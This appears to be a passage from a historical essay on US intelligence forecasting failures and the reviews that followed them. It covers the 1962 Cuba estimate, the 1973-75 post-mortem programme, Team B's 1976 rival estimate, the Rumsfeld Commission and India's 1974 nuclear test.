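Smith, writing in the same CIA journal 43 years later, focuses on the assumption that Soviet leaders understood how Americans felt about Castro. He finds no sign in Kent's article that anyone tested it. He thinks the estimators pictured a Soviet leader as a Russian-speaking version of a Western one, although Kent knew the danger of doing so. He concludes that analysts need a formal procedure, such as listing their assumptions or comparing rival hypotheses, because knowing about an error in thinking does not prevent people from making it.

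This is a good diagnosis, but the case for the remedy is weaker. Smith knew which assumption had failed, whereas an analyst in 1962 would have had many to choose from. He concedes that checking this one might not have changed the judgement about Khrushchev. The check might at least have led the drafters to state the assumption openly, so readers could see how much depended on it.

Zegart thinks explanations like Smith's pay too much attention to how individuals think and too little to how organisations work. She argues that warning analysts should look hardest at anomalies, and the scale of the Soviet shipments was an obvious one. But the agencies had produced four estimates on Cuba or the Caribbean since January, and in each one they had played down the chance of a Soviet base. Repeating that view was easier than persuading every agency to abandon words it had already approved.

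She also argues that warnings got lost between agencies, as they did before 11 September 2001. The Inspector General's evidence only partly fits this claim. Raw reports circulated widely, and the CIA distributed 199 copies of one about large rockets at the port of Mariel. Lost reports also can't explain the estimate if the important ones arrived after it.

The handling of the Mariel report is more revealing because an estimate based on a lack of evidence became a reason to discount new evidence. A source had seen rockets more than 20 metres long, but CIA headquarters added a comment that they were more likely to be SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles, which are only about 10 metres long. The Inspector General found no evidence for the comment beyond the September estimate and some photographs from August, and found no other case like it.

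### Why McCone was right

McCone warned senior officials on 10 August that the Soviets might be sending medium-range missiles, and repeated the warning to Kennedy later that month. In September he cabled from France to urge more flights and express a reservation about the estimate. The Inspector General looked for information that only McCone had, and found none.

McCone assumed instead that the Soviets knew they were behind in nuclear missiles and would try to catch up. The estimators had been slow to draw that inference from their own ICBM figures. McCone also reasoned, wrongly, that the anti-aircraft missiles must be there to block American reconnaissance. The Soviets meant them to protect the nuclear missiles from air attack.

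One correct warning does not show that McCone was generally a better forecaster. Zegart says he always seemed to find signs of Soviet aggression and was often wrong. But a U-2 flight could test his suspicion, with known risks. According to Coffey, Kent asked the drafters whether any of them agreed with McCone. None did, and they left his view out of the estimate, so readers had no sign that the head of US intelligence disagreed with it.

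### What changed afterwards

Reconnaissance was the first thing to change, but not because of the reviews. Kennedy gave blanket permission for U-2 flights on 16 October, before any of the reviewers had reported, and low-level flights began a week later. Killian's board recommended in December that both continue. In February 1963 the US Intelligence Board approved detailed requirements for low-level flights (Lay, 1963, *Memorandum for the U.S. Intelligence Board*).

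Estimating changed much less. In May 1963 McCone asked the consultants to examine the estimating process, and they met for four days. They defended the estimators' general view that the Soviets were cautious, and blamed the failure mainly on the estimators not realising how differently Moscow saw the risk. They rejected official devil's advocates, arguing that nobody would give much weight to a person paid to disagree. They also rejected separate rival estimates as artificial.

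Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's executive director, was disappointed. He thought the consultants were too close to Kent's board of senior estimators, which he still considered "too much of the same" after Kent had brought in new members. By 2007, more than forty years later, new CIA analysts were studying the Cuba case in training and learning to state their assumptions, according to Smith. But Smith offers no evidence that this training had made their forecasts more accurate.

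The consultants had also proposed one or two studies a year of groups of past estimates, to expose biases that a reader of any single estimate would miss. Kirkpatrick noted that people had suggested this before.

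## What did a permanent review staff achieve between 1973 and 1976?

Ten years after Kirkpatrick noted that people kept proposing regular studies of past estimates, the Director of Central Intelligence got a permanent office, the Product Review Division, to review how the US intelligence agencies had performed. The division wrote candid post-mortems and helped warnings and urgent messages reach senior officials faster. It had much less success changing how analysts reasoned, and its post-mortems stopped after a congressional committee used them against the agencies.

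### Thirteen people and no charter

The division grew out of White House complaints about the agencies' analysis, which President Nixon thought was poor. In November 1971 he ordered the agencies to improve its "quality, scope and timeliness". According to Marchio's 2026 history, *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, the director responded in early 1972 with a small review group, which became the Product Review Division two years later. The division had 13 staff, ten of whom each followed a region or subject. Its superiors never approved a charter for it. In May 1974 its deputy chief wrote that some colleagues found it about as welcome as a tax collector and thought it "searches without warrants".

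Richard Shryock, who headed the division, wrote an account of its post-mortems in 1977 for the CIA's internal journal. Shryock, in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*, explains that earlier reviews had failed to convince anyone. When production offices reviewed their own work, readers dismissed the results as self-serving. When a National Security Council subcommittee reviewed the intelligence on the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, intelligence officers suspected policymakers of shifting the blame. Shryock wanted reviewers who understood intelligence work but had little to gain or lose from the verdict. They followed a few working rules:

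- Read everything the agencies published on the subject, and most of the raw reporting behind it.
- Interview as many of the people involved as possible, along with their supervisors and some senior readers.
- Check each account against others, and leave individuals' names out of the report.
- Choose reviewers with experience as analysts, but none who worked on the case.

Under these rules the authors did not judge their own work, which removed one source of the bias in the Cuba reviews. But the division still worked for the director, who was responsible for the agencies' performance and personally asked for five of its seven post-mortems. No one requested a post-mortem on the 1974 coup in Portugal, which also surprised the agencies. For the collapse of South Vietnam, the director settled for a hasty paper written before Saigon fell and a later one whose main drafters were examining their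 own performance. The division wrote only one paper about an intelligence success, and Shryock recalls that nobody asked for another.

The seven post-mortems appeared between December 1973 and September 1975. The table follows Shryock's descriptions.

| Subject | Issued | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Arab-Israeli war, October 1973 | December 1973 | Analysts had ample signs of an attack but predicted no war |
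| Coup in Chile, September 1973 | December 1973 | Analysts covered the turmoil well but gave no real warning of a coup |
| India's nuclear test, May 1974 | July 1974 | Collectors and analysts lost interest after an estimate said India could test |
| Israel's campaign west of the Suez Canal, October 1973 | Late 1974 | A brief study of coverage during the fighting, not a conventional post-mortem |
| Cyprus crisis, July 1974 | January 1975 | Analysts warned of trouble, then played it down shortly before the coup |
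| False alarm about an Arab attack, February 1975 | 1975 | Agency heads should not rewrite estimates using unchecked information |
| Seizure of the US ship *Mayaguez*, May 1975 | By September 1975 | No agency foresaw the seizure, and the news reached the President late |

### A war that rational leaders would not start

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, about a month after William Colby became Director of Central Intelligence. Colby's staff read everything relevant that the agencies had published since May, went through thousands of raw reports and interviewed scores of officers and readers. They issued their review in early December.

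The reviewers found that the agencies had collected plenty of information pointing to an attack, especially in September, and had passed it to analysts. But they found no official warning from any office responsible for finished analysis. One analyst at another agency had told a handful of officials that war might be imminent, but only unofficially and not in writing. The reviewers wrote that the agencies' main conclusions about the likelihood of war had been "quite simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong.

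The reviewers traced the error to a simple argument. The analysts believed that an Arab attack could only end in a disastrous Arab defeat, and that any rational person could see this. They considered President Sadat of Egypt and President Assad of Syria rational, so they concluded that neither would attack.

But a rational leader may start a war he expects to lose if fighting will bring political gains. Some American analysts had understood this. In the spring of 1973, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the Arabs would probably attack in the autumn, mainly for political reasons, if certain conditions arose. Those conditions arose over the summer. The reviewers devoted a section to how analysts could have forgotten this memorandum, but Shryock admits that they never fully explained the lapse. Analysts also underestimated the Egyptian army. In July the CIA and the Defense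 Intelligence Agency (DIA) had stated flatly that it could not cross the Suez Canal in force, which it then did.

The analysts had some excuse for doubting the signs of war, because earlier alarms had proved false. Suppose an analyst had put the chance of war in a given month at 5%, and signs as strong as September's were four times as likely before a war as at other times. Those signs would have raised the chance to only about 17%. The analyst could still reasonably have called war unlikely, but should not have told readers to dismiss a risk of about one in six. The reviewers' reading covered only May to October 1973, so they had little basis for judging how often similar signs had appeared in earlier years without a war.

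Kissinger, by then both Secretary of State and national security adviser, called the review "outstanding", and even the agency heads whose work it criticised praised its candour. The review recommended closer contact between collectors and analysts, fewer raw reports on analysts' desks, better alerts, and a single situation report during a crisis instead of the usual four. It also suggested giving analysis a larger share of the budget. But Shryock concedes that only one recommendation, for some systematic way to present the views of devil's advocates, directly addressed preconceptions. Most of the others would have moved information more efficiently but done little to make an analyst question the belief that Sadat would not start a losing war.

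### Cyprus, a false alarm and the Mayaguez

The Cyprus review provoked the most argument. Analysts had warned that Greece's military ruler, Dimitrios Ioannidis, might try to unite Cyprus with Greece. In early July 1974 they became more reassuring, partly because an untested source reported that he would not act soon. In mid-July Athens sponsored a coup on the island, and Turkey invaded within a week. The reviewers suspected that analysts had again assumed that a rational leader would avoid such a risk. But they judged that analysts had been right about whether the Soviets would intervene and fairly good on Turkey's reaction.

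Some critics complained that the reviewers had the benefit of hindsight. Shryock replied that every post-mortem does, and that the reviewers had blamed analysts for withdrawing a sound warning, not for failing to predict the date of the coup. He argued that if analysts were right to warn in June, they should not have stopped in July.

That argument does not fully answer the complaint. A new report can justify lowering the odds even if the event then occurs, so the reviewers needed to show that this report deserved little trust when it arrived. They had a reasonable case because the source was untested. One official also found factual errors in the review, and Shryock accepts that the official was partly right.

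The February 1975 case involved the opposite mistake, a false alarm. At a meeting to approve an estimate on the Middle East, agency heads changed a key judgement at the last minute to state that the Arabs might attack Israel within days. They relied on recent reports cited by one member, whose own agency had just endorsed a calmer assessment. The reviewers recommended that the board return disputed estimates to the analysts, who could check the new information. They also wanted any agency that contradicted a recent joint paper to tell readers so. Shryock regretted that neither proposal was adopted. He gave the full review only to the head of the agency involved, so analysts elsewhere had little chance to learn from it.

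The *Mayaguez* review dealt with a more practical problem, the delay in alerting senior officials. Cambodian forces seized the American merchant ship in May 1975, and the first urgent message reached Washington at about 5:30 in the morning. The President and the Secretary of State did not hear for another two and a half hours because duty officers were unsure what had happened and did not want to wake senior officials. The CIA's operations centre was the first to notify its own chief, at 6:35, when he normally woke up.

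The reviewers nearly got the length of the delay wrong because they relied on one centre's time stamps. They discovered by chance that a weekend power cut had put the centre's clock out by about half an hour, and corrected the draft. They also found that intelligence officers had no real contact with the officials who warned American merchant ships of danger, and had not known that those officials did this work. A week before the seizure, analysts had learned from public radio broadcasts that South Korea was telling its ships to avoid the area.

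### Faster warnings

Shryock judged the post-mortems "a success, or at least not a failure", and pointed to several practical improvements. But he had a personal interest in this verdict, and he wrote largely from memory and press reports and misdated the *Mayaguez* seizure by a year. Marchio used declassified files and followed the changes beyond 1977, though he is not entirely detached either. He spent years evaluating analysis for the Director of National Intelligence, in an office that took up similar work after 2004, and he wants today's agencies to learn from the division.

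One of the improvements was the Alert Memorandum, a short, explicit warning to senior officials. Analysts could prepare one quickly and agree on the text by secure telephone. Shryock attributes the memorandum partly to the 1973 war review, but Marchio shows that Kissinger also pushed for it. At a meeting in August 1974, Kissinger complained that important intelligence often failed to reach him or the President, and Colby suggested a special alert. The first memorandum appeared the next month.

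Marchio counts fifteen memoranda in the new format in its first year, and Shryock remembers more than twenty by the summer of 1975. The division surveyed the system that summer and found senior officials were reading the memoranda. This was a real change in practice, although the division had helped to create the system it was assessing. The staff of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs said he rarely learned anything new from the memoranda, but they did focus his attention.

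The accuracy of the warnings is harder to judge. Colby recalled some false alarms and many sound warnings, including some that led officials to prevent the predicted event. In a simple count, these successful warnings would look like false alarms, so an evaluator would need to know what officials did in response. The practice was also fragile. After several of its supporters left, the agencies issued no Alert Memoranda between August 1976 and late 1978, then resumed.

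The *Mayaguez* review led the division to overhaul the rules for urgent messages, which varied between agencies. Shryock also credits the division with getting operations centres that had mostly reported to their own chiefs to share procedures and hold conference calls. Colby's staff had already proposed a secure telephone network for these centres before the 1973 war. Shryock believes the changes solved several problems, but he gives no later notification times to compare with the delay in 1975.

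The single crisis report is the weakest of his examples. According to Shryock, it took three years of intermittent work and an order from the President to get the agencies to agree on one in 1976, and they used it in a crisis about two months later. Marchio's account helps explain the delay. A trial in March 1975 showed that the agencies could write a joint report within six hours, but doing so saved no staff time and did not improve the report. DIA also objected to producing the report at the CIA's operations centre.

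The system's main test came in August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the Demilitarized Zone. A joint task force issued eight reports, but the State Department did not take part, and the other agencies kept their own task forces running, which stretched their few Korea specialists even further. The CIA rated the reports "fair to good" at best. Less than two years later, a senior official suggested giving the arrangement "a quiet burial". The agencies had produced a joint report, as Shryock said, but they never used the system in that form again.

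### Attempts to change how analysts reasoned

Colby had wanted to deal with preconceptions directly. Three weeks after the 1973 war began, he told Kissinger that the agencies needed an automatic way to challenge a consensus. The division then spent most of 1974 studying whether to appoint an official devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the prevailing judgement. The consultants who reviewed the Cuba estimate had rejected the same idea in 1963.

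Most of the managers interviewed for the study were against it. Some thought that a person playing a role would take increasingly extreme positions. Others worried that policymakers would not know what to do with a second view that the agencies did not believe. Managers generally wanted analysts and their supervisors to challenge drafts as part of normal work. That was reasonable in principle, but the same analysts and supervisors had failed to challenge the argument about Sadat in 1973. According to the study, managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have any real effect.

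Shryock offered a narrower version. He thought the challenger should help analysts find their blind spots before a paper was finished, and should not share their assumptions or read all the daily reporting. George Carver led the national intelligence officers, the senior specialists then responsible for estimates. He replied that it was rash to assume that majorities were always wrong. The proposal did not require that assumption, because a challenger who was wrong most of the time could still be useful on a question where a mistake would be disastrous.

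In February 1975 Samuel Wilson, Colby's deputy for the intelligence community, proposed as a compromise that Carver appoint a devil's advocate only when a paper was unusually important, its judgements were controversial or an error could do serious harm. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on this. The division had already sent Colby its Cyprus review, which blamed much the same faith in other leaders' rationality and again called for devil's advocates.

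The Key Intelligence Questions, another attempt to direct analysts' work, listed the subjects that mattered most to policymakers so that collectors and analysts could concentrate on them. In late 1974 one of the division's officers reviewed daily reporting on Latin America, Greece, Turkey and Cyprus and found that it had not focused on the Questions. The Questions became less important after a staff reorganisation in April 1976, though officials revived the idea after 2001. Following the list closely would have changed what analysts wrote about, but would not necessarily have made their judgements more accurate.

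The division's most ambitious project was to review finished intelligence routinely, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Marchio's *Review of National Intelligence* traces this effort from a trial in October and November 1974. Officers graded articles for coverage, quality, duplication and relevance to the Key Intelligence Questions. In one exercise they examined 99 articles, mostly from three daily publications, and rated more than half "marginal" or "filler". One article reported that North Korea had more helicopters but did not explain why this mattered. A related item did not make clear whether the helicopters were new or the earlier count had been too low.

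These were useful criticisms of what the agencies chose to print. But the ratings reflected the judgement of intelligence officers, not the policymakers the articles were meant for. The division also did not systematically check whether forecasts came true, so it could not tell whether analysts were becoming more accurate.

The division published its findings in a new journal, the *Review of National Intelligence*, first issued in February 1975. Agency representatives wanted to know who the anonymous reviewers were and why the journal included so little from policymakers. Shryock published a summary of his staff's qualifications; all but one had at least eight years' experience in intelligence. He also suggested sending the journal to a group of policymakers' representatives to get their views, but the agencies worried about letting outsiders read it. The third and last issue appeared in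 August 1976, with a note from the new management saying it did not have enough staff to continue.

### The Pike Committee

The post-mortems had ended almost a year earlier. In 1975 a House committee chaired by Otis Pike investigated the intelligence agencies and obtained several of the post-mortems by threatening a subpoena. According to Shryock, the committee's staff found them extremely useful for attacking the agencies' performance. The committee demanded the right to release classified information from the post-mortem on the 1973 war, and President Ford refused. The administration was far from confident that it would win in the Supreme Court, and Pike was apparently unsure that the full House supported him. The committee eventually backed down without settling who had the right to decide. By then newspapers had quoted some of the post-mortem's harshest passages.

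Colby had ordered the full *Mayaguez* review that August partly to show Congress that the agencies could examine themselves honestly. It was the last post-mortem in the series. Officers who already disliked the reviews could now argue that candour only helped the agencies' critics. Shryock, who was not a neutral witness, accuses the committee of being more interested in condemning the agencies than in understanding them. But legislators could reasonably want to see the agencies' own accounts of their failures, and the reviewers' thoroughness made those accounts especially valuable.

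Shryock lists other causes of the programme's end, including its own shortcomings, bureaucratic politics and the departure of its sponsors, but he doubts that any would have been decisive without the scandals of 1975 and the committee's use of the reviews. Marchio gives more weight to long-standing resistance within the agencies, shown by the division's failure to get a charter. The dates support Shryock's account of the post-mortems. The last one appeared in September 1975, before Colby left in January 1976, Wilson in April and Shryock in June. Their departures help explain why no one restarted the series. Marchio's explanation fits the journal better, because agencies objected to it from the first issue and it outlasted the post-mortems by almost a year.

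Shryock later recommended that future reviews go outside the intelligence community only with the director's approval. That would have discouraged casual leaks but not stopped a subpoena. In October 1976 his successors considered going further, by limiting reviews to how well procedures had worked and leaving out analytical judgements, which "always draw heaviest fire". They decided to write post-mortems only when required. In December 1978 a study by the director's staff found that the intelligence community had no common system for evaluating its analysis.

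## Does a rival team improve an estimate?

In the best-known rival-team exercise, in 1976, a group of outside experts called Team B reviewed the CIA's evidence on Soviet nuclear forces. They believed U.S. intelligence agencies had underrated the Soviet Union for years. They were right about the 1960s, but most of their specific claims about the 1970s were wrong.

### Forecasts that ran too low

After satellites ended the missile-gap scare in 1961, analysts could count existing Soviet launchers well, but they badly misjudged how many more the Soviet Union would add. It had 224 ICBM launchers in 1965 and 1,440 in 1970. The figures below come from Garthoff, who counts 1,371 in mid-1970.

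| Date of estimate | Launchers forecast | Forecast for | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 | Mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 | Mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 | Mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 | Mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The drafters assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and a few hundred well-protected ones would have been enough. In 1964 the drafters wrote, with no agency dissenting, that Moscow did not aim to match the total American force. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter and was deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs.

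The assumption about deterrence is enough to explain the low forecasts. Embarrassment over the missile gap may have made that assumption more attractive, but there is little evidence that the agencies were overreacting to their earlier error. Their estimates of late 1961 and 1962 were still somewhat too high, so they did not go straight from overestimating to underestimating. Even the Air Force, which had exaggerated most in the missile-gap years, forecast only 600 to 900 launchers for 1970.

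### Wohlstetter's count

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, drew public attention to the low forecasts in two articles in *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He compared what defence secretaries had told Congress to expect with what the Soviets later deployed. The top of the forecast range reached the true figure in only nine of 51 forecasts of missile and bomber numbers. Wohlstetter was attacking a popular theory of the arms race, which held that Americans habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat, armed against it and so provoked the Soviets to arm as well. The historian Michael Howard, quoted in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), thought Wohlstetter had refuted the theory completely.

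Wohlstetter's result depended on which years and weapons he counted. He started after the missile gap and counted launchers and bombers. An article in The New York Review of Books argued the opposite, that officials had usually overestimated the danger, citing antiballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. Garthoff's figures support that example. In the late 1960s the agencies thought the Soviets might deploy up to 7,000 ABM launchers, but the Soviets built one system around Moscow and then agreed to a limit of 100. Many of Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts also rested on the same mistaken assumption, so they were far from independent.

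The low forecasts also did not show what the Soviets were trying to achieve. According to Garthoff, the Soviets added 1,050 missile launchers and bombers between 1968 and 1972, and the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. A country trying to catch up would have done much the same as one seeking superiority.

### The 1976 exercise

Price (1980), in *The DCI's Role in Producing Strategic Intelligence Estimates*, reports that from the Nixon years onwards critics accused the CIA's analysts of a "liberal bias" that led them to underestimate Soviet goals. Several hard-line members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the 1974 and 1975 estimates were too complacent and asked for a rival estimate. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

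The CIA had conceded its critics' best point before Team B began work. In a February 1976 paper on the agency's record, which Garthoff reprints, CIA reviewers concluded that the estimates of the 1960s had not conveyed how determined the Soviets were to build a large force. They thought the estimators had underrated the political and military pressures in Moscow to keep building.

Team B consisted of three panels, which worked through the summer and autumn while the regular analysts, Team A, drafted that year's NIE. One panel assessed the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and another assessed Soviet defences against low-flying bombers. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, examined Soviet objectives. In its report, this panel acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen people who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Its members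 and advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, and Daniel Graham, who had recently run the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The accuracy panel thought Soviet missiles were more accurate than the NIE estimated, and the air-defence panel thought American bombers might have much more trouble getting through Soviet defences. Pipes's panel went furthest, arguing that Soviet leaders rejected mutual deterrence and were preparing for a third world war "as if it were unavoidable". It warned that within ten years they might expect to be strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly.

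### What changed in the NIE

The December 1976 NIE described Soviet aims as more threatening than earlier NIEs had. It said the Soviets were striving for forces that would leave them better placed than the United States if war came. The military services thought this too mild and the State Department thought it too strong, so both dissented. Garthoff believes that Team B had little direct effect beyond encouraging the services and making the CIA's wording more cautious. By March 1980 the CIA was again describing the two sides as roughly equal.

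Accounts differ on whether Team B changed the estimate of Soviet missile accuracy. The usual measure is circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads land. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, writes that the agencies put the CEP of the newest Soviet missiles at about 470 metres before Team B challenged them, and generally assumed about 400 metres afterwards. Garthoff attributes later changes to the estimate to Soviet flight tests in 1977 and 1978. Both could be right, because those tests involved improved versions of the missiles, for which the agencies adopted a much lower CEP of 220 to 280 metres. Team B may have influenced the smaller revision, but the larger one followed new evidence.

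Team B had more effect outside the agencies. Its main conclusions quickly leaked to the press, and the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group linked to several participants, campaigned against arms-control agreements on similar grounds. *Team B*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked whether the outsiders had contributed to the American military build-up of the 1980s. This is hard to establish because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 pushed policy in the same direction.

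### Pipes and his critics

Pipes mainly accused CIA analysts of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. He argued that they relied too much on satellite counts and too little on Soviet history, doctrine and military writing. He said this led them to assume that Soviet generals shared the American belief that nobody could win a nuclear war. He also defended the choice of members, arguing that the exercise was meant to test whether the evidence would support a grimmer reading and that a panel sharing the CIA's outlook could not have done this. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) still credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat.

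Mirror-imaging was a real problem. Garthoff thinks Team B missed one of the best examples, the Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to stop at about 250 launchers, but the Soviets built 709. American analysts considered these regions peripheral, while Soviet leaders had American nuclear forces close to their borders.

Garthoff objects that Team B cared more about promoting hard-line views than about improving the estimating process. The two sides met, but nobody afterwards judged whose evidence was better. He also criticises Team B for finding no sign that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without listening for them, and treating that absence as a reason for concern. If finding such a programme would have made the threat more likely, a search that failed to find one should have made it at least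 slightly less likely.

### Checking the claims

The table sets some of Team B's claims against what happened, mostly using Garthoff's account.

| Team B's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviets would have 500 Backfire medium bombers by 1984 | They had 235 |
| They would field a mobile ABM system | They never did |
| They might turn SS-20 intermediate-range missiles into ICBMs | They converted none |
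| The NIE was wrong to expect few SS-16 mobile ICBMs | They deployed none |
| The needs of the civilian economy would not hold back Soviet strategic forces | Growth in military spending fell to about 2% a year from 1976, and weapons purchases hardly grew |

Soviet records make some of these errors look more excusable. Podvig found that in the mid-1970s Moscow planned to deploy about 260 SS-16s by 1985, then gave the missile up in arms talks. Team B was wrong about the outcome but had some reason to worry. The CIA also got Soviet military spending wrong, estimating until 1982 that it was growing by 4–5% a year.

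Missile accuracy mattered most because of its effect on American fears. A warhead's effectiveness against a hardened silo is roughly proportional to *Y*^(2/3)/CEP², where *Y* is its explosive yield, so halving the CEP helps as much as multiplying the yield by eight. According to Soviet documents that Podvig studied, the multiple-warhead missiles deployed in the mid-1970s had a CEP of 650 to 700 metres. The NIE's figure of 470 metres was already too low, and changing it to 400 metres increased the error. A missile with a CEP of 400 metres would have been about three times as effective against a silo as one with a CEP of 700 metres.

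These figures contributed to public alarm about a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when a surprise attack could supposedly destroy most American land-based missiles. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached the capability for such an attack in 1991, ten years after the agencies had credited them with it.

Soviet intentions are harder to check. Podvig's documents show heavy spending on protected silos, mobile missiles and warning systems, all useful for surviving an attack and retaliating. The Soviets also decided against deploying guided warheads, which they would have wanted for a first strike. This is good evidence against Pipes's interpretation, though weapons plans can't prove what every Soviet leader believed.

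### The CIA's review of its own forecasts

In April 1989 the CIA's analysts finished a much broader study of how well the NIEs had forecast Soviet intercontinental forces. Every NIE from 1974 to 1986 had overestimated how quickly the Soviets would replace old weapons with new ones. In 1975, for example, the agencies expected the Soviets to replace more than 90% of their missiles and bombers within ten years, but the Soviets replaced less than 60%. Of 17 new weapons the agencies had forecast since 1970, ten entered service later than predicted, six on time and one early.

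The analysts had used the rapid build-up of the late 1960s as a guide to later deployment, but the Soviets never came near that pace again. An earlier underestimate thus helped to produce a later overestimate. Team B warned the agencies against underestimating Soviet forces two years after the NIEs had begun to overestimate Soviet modernisation.

The 1989 study also shows why an accurate forecast may not be evidence of good analysis. Between 1970 and 1977 the forecast ranges for Soviet nuclear weapons included the true totals. In the mid-1970s this was partly luck, because the agencies expected modernisation to go faster than it did but assumed each new submarine missile carried only about half its actual number of warheads. The study argued that small annual corrections could hide a long-running mistake, and proposed checking each year's forecasts against all those of the past decade. Consultants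 had recommended similar studies of past estimates in 1963.

### The Rumsfeld Commission

Congress tried a different kind of rival team in the 1990s. In a 1995 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies judged that no country other than the major nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada within 15 years. Republicans in Congress thought this judgment was complacent. In 1996 a panel led by Robert Gates, a former Director of Central Intelligence, reviewed the estimate. It found the technical case strong but criticised the drafters for working hastily and leaving out Alaska and Hawaii.

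Congress then created a nine-member commission under Donald Rumsfeld, who had been Secretary of Defense during the Team B exercise. Republican leaders had more say in choosing the members, but the commission included Richard Garwin, a physicist and prominent critic of missile defence. In July 1998 all nine members agreed that North Korea or Iran could develop the ability to hit the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and Iraq within about ten. They added that Washington might not learn of such a decision for several years.

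Six weeks later, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but American analysts had not expected the third stage, and the commission's warning now looked prophetic. In their next major estimate, in 1999, the agencies still covered what countries were "likely" to do but gave much more space to what they "could" do. Some analysts objected that this gave too much weight to implausible developments.

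The commission's assessment looks less accurate over a longer period. In 2006 North Korea first flew the larger missile that had worried American analysts, and it failed within a minute. The country did not test an ICBM until July 2017, 19 years after the report. Iran launched a satellite in 2009 but had still not tested an ICBM by 2025, and Iraq never came close to testing one. The 1995 forecast for the contiguous states held for its full 15 years, to 2010.

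None of this strictly refutes the commission, because it counted the years from a decision whose date might be unknown outside the country. "Could within five years" is compatible with a probability of 5% or 90%, so no one can score it. It can still help a planner who needs to know how little warning to expect. But a reader who took it as a forecast would have been badly misled, since North Korea and Iran had no such missile by 2003 and Iraq had none by 2008.

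### When membership settles the answer

A rival team's verdict is informative only if the team might have reached a different one. Suppose a panel of known pessimists would call an estimate too low 95% of the time when it is too low, and 90% of the time when it is not. A reader who thought the estimate was 50% likely to be too low should raise that only to about 51% after hearing the panel call it too low. If a less predictable panel would call it too low 70% of the time when it is and 20% of the time when it is not, the reader should raise it to about 78%.

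By this measure, the overall verdict of Pipes's panel was worth little, because the organisers had picked members for their views. The panel's arguments could still be useful, since anyone can check an argument, whatever its author's motives. The Rumsfeld Commission had a better mix of members, and Garwin's signature carried weight because he opposed the policy that many readers drew from the report. But the commission concentrated on what hostile countries could do, which made an alarming answer likely no matter who served on it.

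Rival teams are most useful on narrow questions that later evidence can settle, such as a missile's accuracy or the date of its first test. Each side should give probabilities in advance, and an independent person should compare them with the outcome. If only people with strong views are available, the organisers could appoint teams that lean in opposite directions. Garthoff suggests that in 1976 the agencies needed a more imaginative "Team C". Such a team might have asked whether the Soviet economy could sustain the build-up.

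## Do the same failures return after they have been reviewed?

India surprised US intelligence with a nuclear test in 1974 and again in 1998. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, and Hamas surprised it in October 2023. After the first surprise in each case, officials investigated the failure and recommended changes. The American agencies barely carried out several of the recommendations. Israel carried out reforms, some of which lasted for decades, but senior officers still trusted another wrong assumption.

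### India in 1974

In early 1972 American officials received a series of credible reports that India was about to test a nuclear device. That August the agencies judged in a Special NIE that India could produce a device between a few days and a year after deciding to, and that the chances of such a decision were "roughly even". Over the next 20 months they wrote less and less about the subject. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert.

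The Intelligence Community Staff, which had examined the 1973 Middle East war, also investigated why India's nuclear test came as a surprise. *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974) found that India had been a low priority and that the offices concerned had hardly talked to one another. Each seemed to assume that some "other guy" was looking for hard evidence of what India intended. Analysts requested satellite photographs but never asked the photo interpreters to study them. Censors have removed the discussion of those photographs, so it is unclear whether the images would have revealed the test site.

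The agencies had also failed to follow up leads. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the suspicions of John Pinajian, the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientist in India. Indian officials were keeping him away from important people and laboratories, and in April 1973 he concluded that India "may well have decided" to test. The American consul in Bombay reported this conclusion but called it subjective. The reviewers thought it deserved more attention. They also suspected that analysts had lost interest because policymakers weren't interested. Henry Kissinger had commissioned a study of how to respond to an Indian test but did not act on it.

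The reviewers were less convincing when they criticised the 1972 estimate for its "waffling judgments". They thought the odds should have been 60–40 in favour of a decision to test. If 60% was right, an estimate of 50% would have added only (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01 to the expected Brier score. The reviewers also knew that India had gone on to test. George Perkovich, a specialist on the Indian programme quoted by the National Security Archive, says the prime minister probably approved the final preparations in September 1972, a month after the estimate, so even odds seem fair for August. The agencies made a worse mistake later, when they largely stopped looking for signs of a decision they had called as likely as not.

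Richelson (2006) notes in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* that by January 1975 the review staff could list nine actions that agencies had taken on five recommendations. Shryock, who ran the reviews, remembered "some success" in redirecting collection. But an October 1976 memo, the Intelligence Community Staff's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Intelligence Community*, indicates that the recommendations had little impact. The officials who set collection priorities still did not know how much policymakers cared about the spread of nuclear weapons.

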